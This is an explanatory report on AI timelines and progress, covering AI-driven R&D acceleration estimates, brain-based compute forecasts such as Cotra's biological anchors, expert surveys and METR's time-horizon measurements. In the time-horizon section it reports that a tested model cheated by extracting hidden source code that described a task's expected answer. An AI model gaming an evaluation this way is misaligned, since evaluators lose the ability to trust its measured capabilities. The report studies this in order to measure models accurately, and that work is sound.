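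The same month, according to thezvi, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first of its publicly released models to receive that rating. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not qualify. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High as a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could create unprecedented new routes. For self-improvement, the 2025 framework set High at the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical required either a superhuman research scientist or a sustained fivefold increase in the speed of progress.

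A High rating therefore means that a model gives useful help, and a model could qualify for it without being able to design its successor. OpenAI's tests included finding the cause of failed experiments, writing faster code for its chips and reducing the time needed to train a small language model, all tasks where a program can check the result. Good assistants speed up research, but the rating doesn't show that each generation of assistants speeds it up by more than the last.

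### Whether AI progress has sped up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best outside evidence on the pace of progress. METR compared models using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results of several analyses of the data. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's November report, as quoted by thezvi.

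| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR, alternative analyses | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 times | |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 1.88 times | 1.62 to 2.28 |

METR suggests two explanations for why the figure was lower when it included all developers. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Thezvi also suggests that Anthropic may have been behind OpenAI and catching up, in which case it could improve unusually quickly for a while without any feedback loop.

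METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computation used for training was not responsible for the acceleration. It did not think AI could yet contribute very significantly to the most important stages of training entirely on its own.

Anthropic's position shifted over the autumn. Its policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. In the public version of an August report, it said AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version called it plausible that the company exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the figures in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that models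 Anthropic had in July may already have crossed the threshold. In November the company again denied a doubling when it released Mythos 5.2. A day later, in a filing for its share sale, it said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models.

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters for Anthropic's policy but hardly affects whether there would be an intelligence explosion. The result was at least 2 in 32 of the 100 versions of Anthropic's November calculation, so the data are too imprecise to distinguish the two numbers.

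Productivity figures are much higher than the figures for progress. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If the supply of labour had grown twelvefold and nothing else had changed, a doubled pace of progress would mean that λ is only about 0.28. More likely, the staff overestimated their gains, or AI helped most with work that wasn't holding progress back. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the result is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

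Two other estimates are more modest. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) found that the typical participant thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though they reported a threefold gain in speed. Anthropic said its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that each researcher's effective output has more than doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and AI-written code may well be longer than it needs to be.

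Together, this is fairly strong evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence that r is greater than 1. As AI takes over more tasks, it adds research labour, which would raise the pace for a while even if r were 0.7. A self-sustaining explosion would look different from this temporary speed-up only later, once AI did nearly all the work and progress kept accelerating instead of beginning to slow.

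Outsiders may not be able to tell which is happening, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and show other developers how to go faster. Chan and colleagues want governments to place auditors inside AI companies and to require reports on how much research AI does and how fast capabilities are rising. Auditors could examine the confidential evidence without publishing the methods, though the public would still have to trust their conclusions.

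## Timelines based on the human brain

An intelligence explosion couldn't begin until AI systems could do most of the work of AI research. For decades, the best-known predictions of when that would happen were based on the human brain. Forecasters estimated how much computation a brain does, then worked out when people would be able to afford that much.

### Reading a date off hardware trends

The roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because its job seemed simple enough to copy. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, treated it as a device that detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

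1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

The estimate depends heavily on how one scales up. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he had earlier scaled by number of neurons instead of volume and got 10¹³ instructions per second. He checked the larger, volume-based estimate against chess. Deep Blue ran at the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that a champion could apply about a thirtieth of their brainpower to chess. This check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and he could have justified many other numbers in a similar way.

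Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would reach the required power in the 2020s. He was right about the hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card released in 2022, does about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary floating-point operations a second. But he expected intelligence to arrive later than the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he gave 2050 as the date by which robots with computers of this speed would start to rival people.

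In his essay on accelerating returns, Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's computing power from its connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. At the price and speed of the RTX 4090 graphics card, $1,000 bought about 400 times less, though the gap is smaller for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

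Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out the reasoning behind such forecasts:

1. Within several decades, computing power exceeding that of the human brain will be inexpensive.
2. If it is, people will probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades after that.
3. So there will probably be human-level AI before 2060.

In the same year, Chalmers objected to relying on hardware trends. He thought the history of AI showed that software was the biggest bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Moravec and Kurzweil had both recognized this difficulty, but Moravec argued that computing power still determined how fast AI research progressed, and Kurzweil expected the software to come from brain science.

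Chalmers was right that a fast enough computer isn't sufficient. In 2020, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could do about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, well above Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates for the brain, and nobody could make it think like a person. But Chalmers treated software and hardware as separate problems, and machine learning has partly merged them. Training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write. More hardware therefore helps produce the software too, so the computation needed for training is a better basis for a forecast than the computation needed to run the finished system.

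### Carlsmith's estimate

The foundation Open Philanthropy wanted such a forecast to guide its grants, and first needed a better estimate of the brain's computing power. Its researcher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of making that estimate. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) doubted that the brain has an exact equivalent in FLOP/s, so he did not try to find one. He compares the task to building a bridge when the only existing example is made of steel. Studying that bridge could show that 100,000 bricks would be enough for a new one, but it couldn't rule out a better design that uses fewer.

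Carlsmith gave most weight to modelling the signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, so about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 floating-point operations for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought this range would probably also cover learning and the brain's other signals, including chemicals that spread more slowly, though he was uncertain about learning.

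Another method takes the computation used by a network that does part of the brain's work and scales it up to the whole brain. One image-recognition network used about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep up. If matching people fully would take 100 times as much, and recognition uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity, the whole brain comes to between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith described the assumed percentages and multipliers as "very made-up".

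Physics gives a rough upper limit on the computation a computer would need to match the brain. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain, which uses 20 watts, can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The limit isn't strict, because ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, while the brain might do useful work without erasing many.

| Method | Estimate for the whole brain, in FLOP/s |
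|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Retina, using Moravec's figure | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, using neural-network models | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy limit | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication between neurons | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The communication estimate comes from AI Impacts, which compared how quickly brains and supercomputers move information around. Carlsmith had not checked it.

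Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He stressed that neuroscientists don't agree on this. In 2020, a $10,000 chip could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so about ten of them would have reached 10¹⁵.

Training such a system could take far more computation than running it. In the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith gives the example of an image network that needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

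### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's figure in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) to estimate when a company could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first asked how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms. She considered several biological quantities that might indicate the answer, which she called anchors.

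The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, because AI systems learn less efficiently than children. GPT-3, for instance, had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. She then reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already, so she raised her median for the lifetime anchor from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

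The neural-network anchors start from the brain's speed and estimate how much training a network of that size would need. The formula is

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the model does in the time a person experiences as one second, H is the length of a training example in those seconds, and N is the number of examples. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times the brain's rate, because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. She expected such a network to have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and N to rise nearly in proportion to its parameter count.

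Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was the effective horizon length, H, which is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be months for running a company. If a model needs 3 × 10¹³ examples, training it at a horizon of 32 seconds takes about 10³¹ FLOP, which is Cotra's median for short horizons. Her median was 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP for medium horizons, typically about nine hours, and 10³⁸ FLOP for long ones, typically about a year.

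The genome anchor uses a similar formula but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, with each example lasting several years. Kurzweil made the same appeal to the genome's small size against Allen, and Cotra was sceptical of it. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's. By the same reasoning, a company should have been able to train a network to learn new video games within an hour for a little over $2 million, but nobody had.

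The evolution anchor covers all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that does about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over some 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

She then gave each anchor a probability of being the right guide.

| Anchor | Median computation for training, in FLOP | Weight |
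|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | | 10% |

The economist David Roodman objected to combining anchors that contradict one another. A commenter on *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* correctly replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses, not separate measurements of one quantity. Someone who thinks their keys are probably in the car but may be in the kitchen can give each place a probability, although the keys can't be in both. The method's real weakness is that the weights are personal judgements, as Cotra acknowledged.

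### From computation to a date

Cotra then estimated when anyone could afford this much computation. According to Epoch AI's 2022 guide to her model, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP.

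A simplified version shows where the date comes from. If algorithms and prices each improve by a factor of two every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years, the computation available to a developer, adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a factor of

2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) ≈ 2.5 a year

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. The medium-horizon anchor is 10¹¹ times higher, and training compute growing 2.5 times a year would reach it in about 28 years, in 2048. Cotra's full calculation, with all the anchors and limits on each trend, had a median of 2052, with probabilities of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

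Cotra's estimate depended heavily on her assumptions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her probability of transformative AI by 2036 was 18% under her best-guess assumptions, 2% under conservative ones and 45% under aggressive ones. In 2022 she brought her own median estimate forward to about 2040.

### Comparing the anchors with actual training

Published estimates put the training computation for GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. These are about 20 and 500 times the lifetime anchor before Cotra's adjustments, yet neither model had anything like the effect of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra had raised the anchor because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than children, and anyone who had expected them to learn as efficiently would have been wrong.

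The evolution anchor, at 10⁴¹, is 17 powers of ten above the unadjusted lifetime figure. If the computation used in the largest training runs grew fivefold every year, it would cover that distance in

17 / log₁₀ 5 ≈ 24 years

No developer could pay for this much computation. If prices halve every two and a half years, computation becomes only about 800 times cheaper in 24 years, so spending would still have to rise by a factor of around 10¹⁴. Training could reach this anchor only if algorithms improved enormously.

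The evolution anchor is a useful reference point but not a guaranteed upper limit, although some people have treated it as one because evolution did produce human intelligence. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that Cotra counted the computation in animals' nervous systems but left out their environment. Simulating an environment rich enough for intelligence to evolve could take far more computation than simulating the animals. And if Earth was unusually lucky, a possibility Shulman and Bostrom considered, someone repeating the process might have to run it many times.

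### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky had once made such a forecast himself, in a 1996 article that extrapolated hardware trends and predicted a singularity by 2021. He later marked the article as obsolete. In his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argued that estimates based on the brain's computation had never worked and that Cotra's was no exception. He thought brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs doesn't help much in estimating how much the other needs. He compared such estimates to noticing that the brain runs on 20 watts and predicting human-level AI as soon as people can supply a computer with 20 watts.

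He also expected researchers to find new methods that would change how much computation AI needs. A forecast that assumes 2020's algorithms become more efficient at a steady rate would miss such a change. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably discover better ones first.

His comparison with electricity is a good warning against choosing a quantity just because both brains and computers use it. But computation is a better basis for comparison than power. The scaling laws link a network's performance to the computation used to train it, while supplying more power to the same computer doesn't make it more intelligent. Cotra didn't know how much computation in a network is equivalent to a given amount in a brain. She chose the factors of 10 and 1,000 after comparing AI with nature, but the evidence didn't determine either number.

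Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra hadn't made. She assumed only that training one enormous model with 2020's methods might produce transformative AI, not that transformative AI would actually be built that way. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky treats the method as a way to limit the range of plausible dates. If training on a large enough scale would work, transformative AI should arrive by the time someone can afford that training, and a new method could only make it arrive sooner.

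This answers the complaint about new methods, but only by making the median less important. Many readers took 2052 as the date when AI will probably arrive, rather than the date by which one expensive method should be feasible. The limit also holds only if the anchors include enough computation, and Yudkowsky thought nobody could infer from the brain how much is enough.

Yudkowsky also mentioned Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. *Bio Anchors*, a post by the writer Scott Alexander, discusses whether it was suspicious that Cotra's 2020 report settled on 2052. That date might have been a sign that she had adjusted her guesses until the result seemed reasonable. But her later revisions don't fit the joke. The date she gave in 2022 was only 18 years away, so the forecast had moved closer instead of receding.

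### The mistake about algorithms

In a 2026 reassessment, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander concluded that Cotra had been right about most of what her critics attacked. Training computation grew roughly as she predicted, AI improved with it, and no completely new method made the calculation irrelevant. But her median estimate now looked about twenty years too late.

Alexander traced most of the error to algorithms. Cotra had assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but later measurements suggested their efficiency had tripled each year. Her main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that matching a 2012 network's image-recognition performance took 44 times less computation by 2019, an improvement of about 70% a year. She lowered the rate because she thought progress would be slower on a broad task than on a benchmark that researchers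 could target directly. According to Alexander, progress turned out to be faster at the frontier, where there was more left to improve. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

Cotra had expected available computation, counting both hardware and algorithms, to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year in the early 2020s, but the measured factor was 10.7. The error compounded, reaching a factor of about 230 after five years.

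In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model that added feedback from AI doing AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander reports that when John Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's in 2025, the model gave 2030. The simplified calculation gives a similar result. With growth of 10.7 times a year, getting from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor takes less than 11 years instead of 28.

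The agreement between this date and many recent forecasts is less impressive than it seems, because Crox knew how AI had progressed when he corrected the model, and other forecasters had watched the same progress. The correction shows that Cotra's method was sensitive to one bad input, but not that 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is the right target. Progress could also slow before 2030, because spending can't keep growing much faster than the economy.

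Some critics had noticed this weakness earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on a few rough guesses, mainly about hardware but also about algorithms. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research argued that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also thought she was overconfident because she treated the rate as a fixed number instead of a range. A range would have put more probability on early dates, which she had given less than 10%.

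### How much brain science could narrow the date

Better knowledge of the brain would have helped Cotra less than better knowledge of AI research, because even a perfect figure for the brain's speed would have left the twenty-year error about algorithms in place. Carlsmith's preferred range for that speed extends 100 times above and below his central estimate. In the neural-network anchors, a model that runs on 100 times as much computation also has more parameters and needs more examples, so training takes about 10,000 times as much computation. That would delay the date by about ten years at Cotra's slow rate of growth, or about four at the measured rate.

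The horizon length matters more than the brain's speed, and measuring neurons can't determine it. Moving from short to long horizons raises the requirement ten-million-fold, which would take about 18 years to meet at the slow rate and seven at the fast one. Alexander argues that AI's current performance rules out the short horizon, since models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and have not transformed the world. This confuses the length of the examples a model learns from with the length of the tasks it can later do. Language models learned mainly by predicting the next word, and some can now do work that would take a person hours. That suggests skills learned from short examples carry over to much longer tasks, as the short-horizon anchor requires. But developers also train recent models on long tasks, so it is unclear how much of this ability came from predicting words.

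## Timelines based on trends and expert judgement

Forecasters can estimate when AI will reach the human level by asking people who know AI, or by measuring how fast it is improving and extending the trend. Neither method requires comparing brains with computers. People have made such predictions since the 1950s, so many of the predicted dates have already passed.

### The record of dated predictions

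| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do by 1985 | Wrong |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not by 2000 | Didn't happen |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence arrives between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity by 2021 | Wrong |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045 | Open |
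| David Chalmers, 2010 | Human-level AI before 2040 would be a surprise | Disputed |

Simon, one of the founders of AI research, also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Good's failed prediction is harder to judge because he claimed only that the machine he predicted was more likely than not to be built, and even someone who correctly gives each forecast a 60% chance should be wrong four times in ten.

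Chalmers may have made the opposite mistake, overestimating how long AI would take to reach the human level. If the San Diego philosophers who wrote in *Nature* are right that it already has, it took at most 16 years.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. Forecasters most often expected it 15 to 25 years after they were writing. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as those of non-experts and as predictions that had already failed.

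The comparison between experts and non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet column. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, explained in 2016 that Armstrong and Sotala had taken a column labelled "expert authority" to be a list of the experts. The column recorded how a forecaster had arrived at a date, so it left out experts who had used a model or an argument, and it could include a layperson who had relied on expert opinion. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

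AI Impacts also found that people working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. They may know more about AGI, or optimists may be more likely to choose that work. It also found that dates in public statements were earlier than dates in surveys, perhaps because people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it. The correction therefore removes the evidence that experts predict no better than anyone else, but it doesn't show that they predict better.

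### Recent forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts of how AI would perform on particular tests have tended to be too cautious. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected the best model to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, gave 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025.

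Ajeya Cotra describes a similar mistake in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Early in 2026, leading models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours. She predicted that by the end of the year they would complete half of the tasks that take about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be above 15 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had already reached about 12 hours.

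Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's staff had not expected a substantial one. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

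These errors are a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI will fail some test for many years, but a weaker reason to expect AI to do entire jobs sooner, because tests leave out much of what makes a job difficult.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, which asked nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. About 15% of those invited took part. Most groups responded at similar rates, but people with strong views about the future of AI may have been more willing to answer.

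In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore cases such as jury service, where being human is an advantage, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Others gave dates for "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

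| Milestone | 10% chance, 2023 survey | 50% chance, 2023 survey | 50% chance, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Yet the 2023 respondents put the second milestone 69 years after the first. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the questions, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The wording is a more likely explanation. Before giving their estimates, people asked about occupations considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and had to name one they expected to be among the last to be automated. The phrase "every task" doesn't bring those difficult cases to mind.

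Another choice of wording changed the dates. Some respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. Others gave the chance that it would be reached within a fixed number of years, and their answers implied later dates. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. This balances the two wordings but doesn't show which is better.

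The change between surveys is more informative than either date, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost the same. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only about a year between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. Some of the shorter-term forecasts already look too late. The 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to download and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiment, agents were already devising and carrying out methods for training small language models.

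The Forecasting Research Institute published newer results in June 2026, from a panel of experts it had questioned in April and May. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because of that assumption, someone who held the experts' median views would see only a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050.

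### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizons have become the best-known measure of the trend in AI's abilities. METR asks skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / [ 1 + (t/h)^b ]

where t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A task with t equal to h gives a probability of ½. If h is 16 hours and b is 0.83, the model succeeds at 64% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of three-hour tasks, but still fails about 3% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes.

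The hours measure how long a task takes people. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in a few minutes. METR's result applies to tasks like those in its test, which are mostly self-contained and have a definite way to mark the answer, so it doesn't show that the model can do half of everything that takes people 12 hours.

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, and METR can only measure it with a test set that includes enough tasks the model fails. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The following month, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as "nearly saturated". In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, but warned on its results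 page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Small choices in the analysis matter more near the ceiling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake whose correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less. Cheating is also a problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

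The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks seem too short and mean that METR had underestimated the growth.

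### Extending the trend to a month of work

Opus 4.6 is a good starting point for an extrapolation because its 12-hour horizon is below the ceiling. A full-time working month is about 167 hours, so reaching it requires

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings

METR's January figures imply that the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, or every 196 days since 2019. Some later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. The last column of the table shows when the model would succeed 80% of the time on month-long tasks. It assumes that the 80% horizon remains about a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Mythos Preview, so reaching 80% takes another 2.4 doublings.

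| Doubling time | Time for 3.8 doublings | 50% success on month-long tasks | 80% success on month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 | August 2027 |
| 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 196 days | 2 years | February 2028 | June 2029 |

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, gives a reason to expect slower growth. Developers used to devote very little of their computation to reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, it can't keep growing much faster than the total does. The post forecast this slowdown for 2026 or 2027.

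Even if the fastest row is right, a model that succeeds half the time can't be left to do a month's work by itself. A project that needed all ten of its tasks to succeed, each with a 50% chance, would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Checking helps only if someone can recognise a failure without repeating much of the work.

The extrapolation also doesn't cover work that lacks a clear measure of success. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when they had to use judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.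 The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from actual research are also lower than the benchmark results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them.

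These figures put the 50% horizon well below METR's, but they show fast growth. In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. Fitting METR's curve to the four percentages gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which is one doubling every five months. At that rate, OpenAI's agents would reach a 50% horizon of one working month around May 2029. Four percentages are very little data, though, and OpenAI may have estimated success differently from METR.

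Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, focuses on the 80% horizon and reaches a less optimistic conclusion. He argues that on OpenAI's tasks it grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is therefore widening. The two results are compatible, because agents can get better at long tasks while still failing at some short ones. His measure matters more to a company that wants to leave its agents unsupervised. Naam also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

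### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. The group's later forecasts show how quickly dates can change. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He means a system so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

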